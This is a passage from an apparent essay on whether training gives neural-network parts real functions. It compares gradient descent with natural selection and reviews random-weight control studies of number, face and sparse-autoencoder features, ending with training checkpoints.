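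Suppose we add a second unit to the small network, one that already supplies the right answers by itself, 1 for the row and 0 for the column. Our unit still adds 0.15 to each, so the answers are now 1.15 and 0.15, both too high. In the first training step, the weights on the ends of the row now fall by 0.075, whereas before they rose by 0.425. The images and our unit's starting weights are unchanged, but the second unit has removed the error that would have turned ours into a row detector.

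Some neuroscientists think that synapses compete for a substance that the receiving cell makes in limited amounts. When experimenters supply plenty of it, the separate zones for the two eyes don't form. In a neural network, the remaining error is the closest thing to a limited resource. Once some units have eliminated it, nothing increases the other units' weights, and weight decay gradually shrinks them. By Garson's standard, the weights of one network are much more like a population than the rocks on a beach are.

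Requiring an effect on the loss also excludes cases like the man on the electrified pole, who counted against Wright's formula. Many units output zero when their total input is negative. If every training image gives such a unit a clearly negative total, its output is always zero, and tiny changes to its weights don't alter that. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged and the unit keeps outputting zero. On Wright's formula, outputting zero would be the unit's function, because it explains why the unit continues to do so. But it has not lowered the loss or helped the unit outlast any rival.

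Francis Crick made a related complaint about theories of selection in the brain. He said that nearly any theory could claim to be about selection, because any theory has to explain why some synapses grow stronger and others weaker. Garson answers that if two connections have no influence on each other, one can grow stronger with use while the other weakens without any selection between them. Ordinary networks contain few pairs that are independent in this way, because all the weights contribute to the same answers.

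Unlike the fibres from a kitten's deprived eye, which withdraw, a weight that loses out stays in the network as a smaller number unless someone removes it afterwards. It is natural to count a weight as retained if it keeps a value well away from zero. This is reasonable under weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, so a weight stays large only if training keeps pushing against the decay. Without decay, the untouched corner weights last as long as any others, so we can learn nothing from persistence alone.

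### Changes that are not random

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, and selection then favours the few that do. Gradient descent first calculates which small changes would reduce the loss and then makes only those. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection.

The difference goes deeper than the source of the changes, because natural selection works on variants that have already succeeded or failed, while gradient descent never compares the network before a step with the network after it. If we take a second step in the one-unit example, again with a step size of 1, the weights overshoot and the loss rises from 0.065 to about 0.14. Nothing restores the old weights, and the third step starts from the worse network. The second premise is therefore loosely worded. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how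 a very small change in it would affect the loss, and we can rely on the actual result to match only when the steps are small enough.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters to the theories of representation they discuss. They argue that in both processes, optimisation creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This may be enough for the network as a whole, since the loss sets a standard that its answers can meet or miss. But a standard for the network's answers doesn't settle whether the line unit has a job of its own.

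Arthur (2026) gives a more detailed defence in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Arthur tries to explain how complex arrangements arise in systems that have no population and don't reproduce, and sets three conditions: the system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as persistent as the ones shortly before it. Together, these conditions allow improvements to build on earlier ones.

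Arthur's main illustration, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, whose combination is a 23-letter phrase. If we spin all the wheels once a second, the phrase should take about 10²⁵ years to come up. If we leave each wheel alone once it shows the right letter, it should take about ten minutes, even if we have to find the letters one at a time and use a single lock that is never copied.

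According to Arthur, gradient descent on small random batches of data meets the three conditions. The weights vary from step to step, poor settings produce large gradients and so change quickly, and a small step size makes each state resemble the last. Arthur concedes that the changes are biased towards lower loss, but sees little harm in counting biased search as selection. Breeding animals is still selection even though breeders also control which variations appear.

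The comparison with breeding is helpful but incomplete. A breeder may influence which puppies are born, but then chooses among them, and gradient descent has no such second stage. Arthur's measure of success also needs care when applied to single weights. The corner weights in our example never change, so they are as persistent as anything in the unit, yet they accomplish nothing. Arthur could reply that they fail the first condition, since they don't vary. That is fair, but it means we can't infer from a weight's stability that training settled on it for a reason.

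Garson's theory raises a further difficulty because it distinguishes selection among synapses from what neuroscientists call neural construction. In J. Z. Young's 1964 model of learning, synapses first produce various behaviours at random, and a successful behaviour then strengthens the synapse responsible and weakens its rivals. In Donald Hebb's 1949 model, a connection simply grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. On Garson's view, selection, as in Young's model, can create new functions, while construction, as in Hebb's, at best amplifies existing ones.

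Gradient descent appears to combine construction with selection. It resembles construction in strengthening connections where they are needed, and construction alone would give trained parts no new functions on Garson's theory, the best-developed theory of selection without copying. But Garson doesn't exclude construction for being directed. He says that selection among synapses doesn't require a random starting supply, and that directed growth could come first and competitive elimination afterwards. Construction typically lacks a different feature of selection, which is that one synapse affects another's chances of survival. We saw such effects in the network with two units, where the second unit's success reversed the changes to the first. The kittens' brains also combined construction with selection. Antonini and Stryker found that while the deprived eye's fibres shrank, those from the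 other eye grew longer and more branched than normal.

Some stages of training involve trial and selection. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often have people or other AI systems rate its responses, then adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. This resembles an animal that tries several actions and repeats the one that brought food. However, these stages test and select whole responses rather than parts of the network, and they still use gradients to adjust the weights.

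### Where the variation comes from

In evolution, mutation adds new variation in every generation. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argue that a network gets its variation only once, in the random weights it starts with. Gradient descent then strengthens useful patterns and weakens the rest until the network settles. Adding new variation later disturbs what the network has learned, because a gradient in a new direction affects the whole network. Erden and Faltings argue that this helps explain why networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

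On this picture, training resembles a sieve. Arthur discusses Neander's example, in which someone pours beads of different sizes through a column of ever finer meshes. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, as in Sober's toy, but no new sizes appear on the way, so the sieve doesn't meet Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection. Arthur disagrees with Erden and Faltings about training because he thinks every step supplies new variation, while they find none.

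The one-unit example at least partly supports Arthur on this point. Its nine weights all started at 0.1, so training had no variety among them to select from, yet it still produced a row detector. Training produced the value 0.525, which none of the weights had at the start, whereas a sieve only lets through beads that were already there.

Erden and Faltings' picture fits better when we ask which unit gets which job. If two units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, their gradients are also identical, and ordinary training can never make them differ. Random starting weights prevent this. One unit may begin with a slightly stronger response to rows and another to columns, and training can enlarge these differences. Chance may therefore decide whether unit 12 or unit 40 becomes the line detector. How training then changes unit 12 depends on the images and the loss.

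Parts could have selected functions even if all the variation were supplied at the start. Garson's theory requires that something lasted longer than its rivals because of what it did, but not that new variation followed. Erden and Faltings' point does limit how much selection could explain. A sieve can explain why small beads are at the bottom, but sorting alone can't explain how anything as intricate as a curve detector came to exist. Explaining that would require a process that builds on its own results.

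### One loss for the whole network

The loss doesn't score the line unit separately, so one might object that training can select only the network as a whole, and that its parts come along with it, as the green colour comes along with the balls.

Organisms raise the same problem. A beetle survives or dies as a whole, with its colour, its legs and its gut. Biologists can still say that selection favoured green, because many beetles with different combinations of traits have lived and died, and the green ones did better on average. A network in training is a single combination of parts, so we can't average across combinations in this way.

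The loss is a single number for the whole network, but gradient descent uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change to each weight alone would affect it. We can also calculate the effect of changing the activity of a unit or a feature. In this respect, training distinguishes between the parts of a network more finely than natural selection distinguishes between the traits of one beetle.

However, each entry is valid only for the network in its current state. Suppose our single unit starts with an outgoing weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5. A positive response to the row now lowers the answer, which should rise. After one step, the weights on the ends of the row are −0.475, the weight on the centre is −0.55, and the unit responds to the row with −1.5. Training has again made the unit respond more strongly to the row than to the column, but with the opposite sign. How a unit develops depends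 on how the rest of the network uses its output, much as whether a mutation helps an animal can depend on the animal's other genes.

The gradient at the end of training is also a poor guide to what a part is for. Once our network gets both answers right, the errors are zero, so every gradient is zero. The gradient is therefore the same for the row weights, which are essential to the answers, and the corner weights, which have never mattered to them. These weights differ in how they got their values, so if training gives parts purposes, we have to look for those purposes in the steps of training.

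Garson describes selection at several levels in the brain, among synapses, whole nerve cells and possibly groups of cells, and warns that selection at one level needn't be selection at another. For example, a cell that forms many connections may be more likely to survive, but this doesn't make any particular connection last longer. The same caution applies to neural networks, because gradient descent directly changes only the weights. To claim that it selected a unit, a feature or a circuit, we need to show that the part's weights changed together because of what the part did, and that the effect we name as its purpose was the one that reduced the loss. This is easy to show for the row detector, where one unit does the whole task, but much harder for a circuit whose weights also serve other tasks.

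### Learning from feedback

Some philosophers think the comparison with evolution is unnecessary. They hold that learning can create functions on its own, as long as the results of what a system does affect what it does later.

Fred Dretske developed such a view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). An animal has an internal state that occurs when some condition holds in its surroundings, and so indicates that condition. Through learning, the state comes to control a movement *because* of what it indicates. It then acquires the function of indicating that condition, and can later go wrong by occurring when the condition is absent. In an earlier version of his theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, what a state represents depends on the information it carries at the end of a learning period.

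Training fits this account well in that engineers usually know exactly when they stopped changing the weights, whereas an animal's learning period has no obvious end. It fits less well in that Dretske describes learning as giving a job to an indicator that already exists. Our unit indicated nothing at first, because it responded to the row and the column with the same 0.3. The step that raised its outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.71 also changed its incoming weights so that it responded differently to the two. Training therefore created the indicator and gave it a job at the same time. This seems to strengthen the case for a function, since the unit's usefulness now explains its sensitivity to rows as well as its influence on the answer.

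Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival. On his account, functions belong primarily to what the whole system achieves, and inner parts matter because they help to explain how it achieves this. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies an account of this kind to language models. He warns that a pattern inside a model may mirror the layout of a map or the similarities between colours by coincidence, or because both resemble some third thing that the model actually uses. The pattern represents the map only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains the model's success.

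On Shea's approach, it doesn't matter whether each weight had rivals, because feedback on the network's answers is enough. The condition on the line unit is also weaker. The network as a whole has the function of sorting rows from columns, and the unit only has to help explain how the network does so. This makes the unit's role closer to a contribution in Cummins's sense, except that the history of training now determines which capacity counts. An informative analysis of how a network mislabels dogs would no longer be enough to give its snow unit a function, because the feedback did not reinforce mislabelling dogs.

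Feedback can still reinforce behaviour that nobody wants. Garson gives the example of drug addiction, in which a behaviour becomes established because it releases dopamine in the brain's reward system. On his theory, releasing dopamine is therefore one of the behaviour's functions, even though the reward system evolved to reinforce things like eating and sex. The two functions come from different selection processes and conflict. Training could likewise give a unit in a diagnostic network a function the engineers don't want, if the unit lowers the loss on the training images by detecting the markers on X-rays.

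Goldstein and Levinstein use a board game to show how much a simple loss might select for. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, and it learned to continue them with legal moves. The loss depended only on the model's predictions of the next move, yet probes could recover from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited this activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

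Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training a model to predict the next word, or the next move in Othello, can select for the ability to keep track of something else, because doing so is an efficient way to predict well. This is plausible for the Othello model, since knowing where the pieces are helps greatly in predicting legal moves. But the probes and edits tested the finished model, so they can't rule out that the board-tracking parts first arose for some other reason and only later became useful for choosing moves.

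## Parts that look purposeful but are byproducts

Even if training can give parts purposes, a part may look purposeful without having one. Biologists have the same problem with body parts, which *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) introduces with the example of a church in Venice whose dome rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, a tapering triangular space remains between them. Anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets such spaces, but in this church mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the pictures.

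Biologists now call a trait of this kind a "spandrel". It is a byproduct of the process that made the system, and no selection process kept it for its own effect. Examples include the heart's thump and the row detector's stronger response to the column after its first training step.

Gould and Lewontin mainly objected to their colleagues' standards of evidence. They accused them of dividing an animal into traits, inventing a use for each one, and inventing another whenever the first failed, without considering that a trait might have no use. Researchers could easily do the same with combing, the curve detectors' extra response to short lines that stick out from a curve. If combing turned out not to help the network recognize wheels, somebody could propose that it helps with fur, and then propose another use if that failed too.

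A vestige is different because it once had a function. Some cave fish that are blind as adults still begin to grow eyes as embryos, though their kind has lived in darkness for many generations. Darwin compared such organs to letters that are still written but no longer pronounced, like the "k" in "knife". If engineers retrained an image classifier on X-rays, its dog-head detectors could become vestiges. The untouched corner weights in the one-unit network are not vestiges, because they never helped to lower the loss.

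A part can also gain a use later. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation—A Missing Term in the Science of Form*, discuss traits that arose for one use, or for none, and later became useful for another. Feathers may have kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. Gould and Vrba call the new use an "effect" and reserve "function" for what selection originally shaped the trait to do. On Graham's definition, though, a repurposed part acquires a new function once selection has kept it for the new effect.

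An example from Darwin shows how to test a claim about purpose. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull help its head pass through the birth canal, but they must have arisen for some other reason, because young birds and reptiles have them too and only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin looked for the trait in animals that have no use for it. Researchers can make a similar comparison by applying their methods to an untrained network with random weights.

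### Eighty per cent of the genome

Biologists had a long public argument over a case where they lacked this comparison. Less than 2 per cent of the human genome's about three billion chemical letters code for proteins. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the genome. To count as functional, a stretch of DNA only had to take part in one of the biochemical events the project measured, in at least one type of cell. For example, the cell might copy the stretch into RNA, or a protein might attach to it.

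*On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur and colleagues, 2013) objected that the ENCODE consortium had confused what DNA does with what selection kept it for. If a stretch of DNA matters, harmful mutations in it tend to die out, so it changes little over evolutionary time. By that standard, Graur and colleagues argued, less than 10 per cent of the genome is functional. Members of the consortium and others replied in *Defining Functional DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2014) that every kind of evidence has gaps, and that comparisons between species can miss functions that are new to one of them.

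Some biochemical activity would occur in any long stretch of DNA. Suppose a protein attaches wherever it meets one particular sequence of six letters. With four possible letters in each position, that sequence appears in random DNA about once every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, or more than 700,000 times in a genome of three billion letters. Sean Eddy (2013), in *The ENCODE Project: Missteps Overshadowing a Success*, therefore proposed putting long stretches of random DNA into cells and measuring how much of it would count as active. We need that baseline to judge whether ENCODE's figure of 80 per cent is high.

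The contribution account wouldn't support the 80 per cent figure either, because Cummins requires a part's activity to help explain some capacity of a larger system. A protein that attaches to DNA with no further effects doesn't meet that requirement.

When researchers find that a unit responds to curves or faces, they have measured an activity, as biologists do when they study a genome. But a network is much easier to randomise.

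### Number detectors without training

Shuffling the line unit's weights shows how common line detectors might be in a random network. The unit has nine weights, three 2s and six −1s, which can be arranged on the grid in 84 ways. In every arrangement, the unit's highest total is 6, which it reaches when only the three pixels under the 2s are lit. In eight of the arrangements, those pixels form a row, a column or a diagonal. If we shuffled the weights in each of a thousand copies of the unit, we should expect about 95 to detect straight lines. These would be as selective as the trained unit, but no process would have kept them because of that selectivity.

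*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reports something similar for number. The researchers trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a task that didn't require counting. They then showed it 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 items, drawn in three styles to separate number from appearance. The first style used dots of random size and spacing, the second kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used various shapes spread over an equal overall area.

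Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number of items in a picture but not with the picture's style, and if the style did not change the effect of number. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer they examined, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) met this test. Each responded most to a particular number of items and less as the number moved away from it, much as certain cells in a monkey's brain do. A small second network, trained on these units' responses, correctly judged whether two pictures contained the same number of items 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

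A network can have number-selective units without having learned to recognise objects. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in AlexNet after shuffling the weights in each convolutional layer. They too used dot patterns for numbers from 1 to 30, in three styles of picture. Shuffling the weights keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, as in the example with the line unit.

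Simple responses can combine to produce tuning to a particular number. Suppose one unit responds only to more than ten dots, and more strongly the more there are, while another responds only to fewer than ten, and more strongly the fewer there are. A later unit that has a constant positive input and is inhibited by both is most active at exactly ten dots. Random weights could produce many such combinations. The number-selective units in the trained network may work differently. When Nasr and colleagues removed the units whose response simply rose or fell with number, the tuning hardly changed.

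Zhang and Wu (2020) compared trained and untrained networks in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. They took the architecture that Nasr and colleagues had used, set its weights to random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and applied the same test to the same number of pictures. In this untrained network, 12.8 per cent of the units were number-selective, a higher percentage than in the trained one.

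Zhang and Wu also think the test itself is unreliable. Nasr and colleagues used only seven pictures for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the proportion of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2 per cent, and with 80 it fell to zero. The untrained network's number-selective units also largely disappeared as they added pictures. They conclude that neither network has a sense of number.

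Most of the units probably failed because they responded to style as well as number. Adding pictures doesn't hide a real effect of number, but it makes a slight effect of style easier to detect, and any detectable effect of style disqualifies a unit. A disqualified unit could still carry a good deal of information about number, so the fall to zero is weaker evidence against the units than it seems. Units can pass this strict test, though. When Zhang and Wu trained another network specifically to report the number of items, about 60 per cent of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

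Even that network's ability to judge number was limited. It was right on 95.6 per cent of new pictures like those in its training set, but on only 64.2 per cent when the items varied 50 per cent more in size. Most of its errors were on larger numbers.

An untrained network scores at least as high on the same test, so the original 9.6 per cent isn't evidence that training on objects produced these units, whoever is right about what they detect. On the selection account, their tuning to number doesn't give them a purpose unless we have another reason to think that training kept them for it.

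### Faces in random weights

The evidence for face-selective units in untrained networks is better. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues created 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights and examined the last convolutional layer, which has 43,264 units. They showed the networks greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 units per network responded significantly more to faces than to the other objects.

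With so many units, some would pass the test by luck. Baek and colleagues counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand tests, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone should therefore produce about 43 positive results, roughly half of them in favour of faces, which is far fewer than the 250 observed. The units also responded more strongly to faces from collections that the researchers hadn't used to find them, which units that passed by luck would not do.

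The units responded less when Baek and colleagues scrambled the faces, which keeps local details such as eyes and skin texture but disturbs their layout, so the units were not reacting to those details alone. When the researchers constructed images to activate these units strongly, much as in feature visualisation, the images had a face-like arrangement.

The weights behind this unit were all random, but if someone found such a unit in a trained network, the same results would make a persuasive case that it was a face detector, and perhaps even that training had made it one. Baek and colleagues suggest that faces are easy to pick out because they share a simple layout that differs from that of most other objects. They tested this idea on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train AlexNet, and found selective units for 39 of them. A category tended to have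 more selective units if the network responded to its pictures in similar ways and to other pictures differently.

These networks had learned no task, so nothing in them used the face units. To detect faces with these units, Baek and colleagues had to train a separate classifier on their responses, as in a probe. The classifier did almost as well with 465 face units from untrained networks as with all 43,264 units in the layer.

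### Features in a scrambled language model

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check, because researchers use them to find features in language models that are not visible in any single unit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of each model. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) as they enter the model. A third version was the model before training.

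An autoencoder produces far too many features for people to describe, so Heap and colleagues used a large language model. The model wrote a description of a feature based on passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

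The randomised versions scored worse than the trained ones in small models, such as the one with 70 million weights, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of trained and random models about equally well by several measures.

A model with random weights can have describable features because its input is already orderly. The word "Tuesday" enters the model as the same list of numbers every time. Random weights transform that list in much the same way each time, so "Tuesday" still has a characteristic direction in later layers, and an autoencoder can find it. Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by feeding the trained model fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

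However, the features differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" and 2 for one that responds equally to four different words. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depend more on meaning and less on particular words. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. A feature for dates and a feature for "Tuesday" may both get high scores for their descriptions, but the date feature is much better evidence that the model has learned something.

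In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they fixed the weights that detect each feature at random values. In another, they did the same to the weights that write the feature back, which give its direction in the layer. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the directions move during training as long as each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

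The headline results for the baselines and the fully trained autoencoders are close, but the near-matches come mostly from the soft-frozen baseline. On automated descriptions, a baseline scored 0.87 and a fully trained autoencoder 0.90. Another test measured whether one fact in the model's answers could be changed without disturbing others, such as which country Paris is in but not which language its people speak. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. The strictly frozen baselines did worse on several tests, scoring roughly 0.6 for editing facts.

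The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The layer in the main experiment has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move a long way towards something the language model has learned.

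Still, the strictly frozen baselines scored higher than they would have if the tests measured only what an autoencoder had learned. With random weights determining when features were active, about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. The same thing happened with the shuffled line units, where there were enough random detectors that many looked well made.

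Another test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

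### What a trained network can do without

The controls show that selectivity can arise without training. Other experiments show that trained networks also have properties that their tasks don't require.

Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged some of the training data so that a grammatical property, such as tense, couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still decode the property from the models' activity. Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. The new task didn't require the information, but it was easier to keep than to remove.

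Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether image classifiers need units that respond mainly to one category. Meta AI (2020) illustrates the question with car exhaust, which correlates with a car's speed but doesn't propel the car. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that penalised this selectivity. In one network, selectivity fell to less than half its usual level without any loss of accuracy. When they pushed selectivity above its usual level, accuracy dropped.

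The small classifier with the units H and V shows how this is possible. It answers "horizontal" when H − V is positive. We can replace its two units with A = 2H + V and B = H + 2V. A − B still equals H − V, so every answer stays the same. A common measure of selectivity is the difference between a unit's average response to its preferred category and its average response to the others, divided by the sum of those two averages.

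| Unit | Bright row | Bright column | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 0 | (6 − 0) / (6 + 0) = 1 |
| A | 12 | 6 | (12 − 6) / (12 + 6) = 1/3 |

So a network can sort lines with highly selective units or with much less selective ones. A network trained under a penalty on selectivity learned to do the task another way, but an ordinary network may still depend on selective units such as H, as Prince and colleagues' removal experiments suggest. Leavitt and Morcos's result instead counts against the claim that selective units must be there because the task can't be done well without them.

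Some units in InceptionV1 respond to both cars and dogs. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network has these mixed units because they save space. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) suggests that units may also come to respond to unrelated things incidentally. A unit's random starting weights may happen to favour two features, and training can then strengthen both, even if the layer has plenty of room to keep them apart.

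A rough calculation shows that features should often share a unit by accident. If each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 units at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit. About five pairs should therefore share a unit, even though at least 900 units remain free. If sharing existed only to save space, it should disappear once a layer had units to spare, so where it persists, at least some of it is probably a byproduct.

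### One task, many insides

How far can the inside of a network depart from what its task requires? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for a simple kind of network. In a linear network, units only add up their weighted inputs and never turn negative totals into zero. With two layers of weights, the output is

*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

where *x* is the list of inputs and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the tables of weights for the two layers. If we multiply *W*₁ by any invertible table *Q* and multiply *W*₂ by its inverse to compensate, the product stays the same. The hidden units between the layers now respond differently, but the network gives the same output for every input. The change from H and V to A and B is a case of this.

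There is even more freedom than this suggests, because one layer can add something that the next layer cancels. Let *p* be 1 if the top left pixel is lit and 0 if it is dark, and define

A = H + 100*p*  
B = V + 100*p*

Both units now respond overwhelmingly to the corner pixel. That response never affects an answer, because A − B is still H − V and the network sorts lines exactly as before. Yet anyone who looked at the images that activate the units most would call them corner detectors.

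Braun and colleagues show that networks which solve a task perfectly can have almost any hidden activity, as long as it keeps the information the task needs. For example, they chose weights for a small linear network so that its hidden representations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant. They also adjusted the weights of a nonlinear network trained to read handwritten digits, so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

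The elephant in such a network isn't there for any reason to do with digits. But the fact that such a network can exist doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like it. Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that would solve the task, however they were found, and training may reach only a small part of that range. Before they altered the digit-reading network, its representations reflected its task.

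They therefore looked for pressures that would tie a network's internal workings to its task. In the linear case, resistance to small errors in the weights is enough, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs are not. The corner example shows why resistance to weight errors is enough. Suppose the middle column and the top left pixel are lit. Then H is −1 and V is 5, while A is 99 and B is 105, so both versions of the network get a difference of −6 and correctly answer "vertical". Now suppose the outgoing weight of the first unit becomes 10 per cent too large.

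| Version | Difference after the error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| H and V | 1.1 × (−1) − 5 = −6.1 | vertical |
| A and B | 1.1 × 99 − 105 = 3.9 | horizontal (wrong) |

The same percentage error does more damage when the hidden activity is larger. In the linear networks, with the noise scaled suitably, the expected extra loss depends on the squares of the hidden activity and the outgoing weights. The solutions with the lowest extra loss leave out activity that the task doesn't need. Weight decay and other procedures that favour small weights may have a similar effect. This is a reason to expect a network trained with weight decay to have fewer useless parts than the full range of solutions would allow.

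The task may not give each unit a purpose, though. Even in the most constrained linear solutions, it determines only how similar the layer's responses to different inputs are. The units can divide up that activity in many ways, because rotating the whole pattern doesn't change the similarities. In a linear network, then, a layer may separate rows from columns because of the task, even if it is an accident that unit 12 is the one that responds more to rows. Networks that turn negative totals into zero have less freedom in how they divide up the activity, because rotating it usually changes what the next layer receives.

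### What random networks leave open

Defenders of a finding can reply that an untrained network can contain structure too. Heap and colleagues themselves note that a randomly initialized language model preserves the structure of its input and may even amplify it. An autoencoder that finds a "Tuesday" feature there could therefore be describing the model correctly. Similarly, the face units in a random AlexNet really do respond to faces.

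On the contribution account, even byproducts can have functions. Once Baek and colleagues had attached a classifier to the random network, the combined system could detect faces, and the face units helped to explain how. But that function depends on the classifier they added and trained, so it doesn't support the claim that the units were there to detect faces beforehand.

A second reply is that networks with similar overall scores can still have different parts. The entropy results support this, since trained and random language models had features with similar scores but different content. The result can also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from trained chess models much better than from random ones. For number, *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports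 a contrast between a trained and an untrained AlexNet. Groups of units in the trained network coded number in real scenes, although the training was not about number. The paper attributes this coding to repeated exposure to complex pictures. Tests that use dots on a plain background may be too easy to show what training adds.

Researchers can answer this reply by testing whether the trained network's number-selective units do something that a random network's don't, such as responding to number across cluttered photographs, rather than whether a random network has any such units. If they do, training is the obvious candidate explanation. But the difference alone doesn't show that training kept the units for number, since a side effect of training would also be missing from a random network.

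A response that arises by chance may later become useful. The gaps in a mammal's skull didn't arise to ease birth, but selection could have preserved them because they did. A random control is evidence about how a response can arise, but it can't establish whether training later kept the response because of what it does.

Baek and colleagues have some evidence on this for faces, from networks trained on three sets of photographs: a reduced version of ImageNet with no recognisable faces, the ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no category for them, and ImageNet with face pictures added. Compared with those in untrained networks, face units were less selective after training on either of the first two sets and more selective after training on the third. Even with the added faces, the trained networks had fewer face units than the untrained ones. Baek and colleagues suggest that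 training sharpened the units that already responded strongly to faces and eliminated many of the weaker ones.

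## What the training record shows about a part's purpose

Baek and colleagues learned what training does to face units by comparing networks before and after it. Most interpretability researchers study only the trained network. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She argues that people who examine only the finished network easily arrive at just-so stories, like the tale of how the leopard got its spots. She opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a gracious host. They could see that the bird was being tricked only when they considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved.

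Experiments on the finished network can mislead too. In the network with the units A = H + 100*p* and B = V + 100*p*, the two responses to the corner pixel cancel. Suppose a researcher shows this network a lit middle row and a lit corner, and removes the corner response from A alone. A falls from 105 to 5 while B stays at 99, so the network wrongly answers "vertical" and the corner response looks essential.

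Saphra concedes that some claims about a network don't require studying its training. She writes that even ancient people knew that "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last is a joke about an old theory that the brain cools the blood, and it shows that such claims can be wrong. But researchers can establish from the finished network alone that a unit fires when some property is present, or that a layer contains certain information. Most findings about curve detectors are of this kind. Saphra also grants that watching a network train isn't enough to support causal claims, which require interventions.

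### Saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of all of a network's weights at one moment in training. Researchers who study training often use the Pythia language models because their developers published so many checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used 154 checkpoints per model. The first eleven come from the first 512 steps, and the rest come every thousand steps up to step 143,000, when the model has processed about 300 billion tokens.

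A checkpoint still works, unlike a fossil wing, so researchers can run every test on it that they would run on the finished network, including ablation. They can also restart training from the same random weights, with the same data in the same order, and change one thing. Biologists can repeat evolution this way with laboratory bacteria, but not with the ancestors of birds.

Saphra's team trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new text differently. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it as training continued, although some other models crossed over to the better cluster. In Saphra's account, this ruled out the possibility that one cluster simply contained models that were slower to train.

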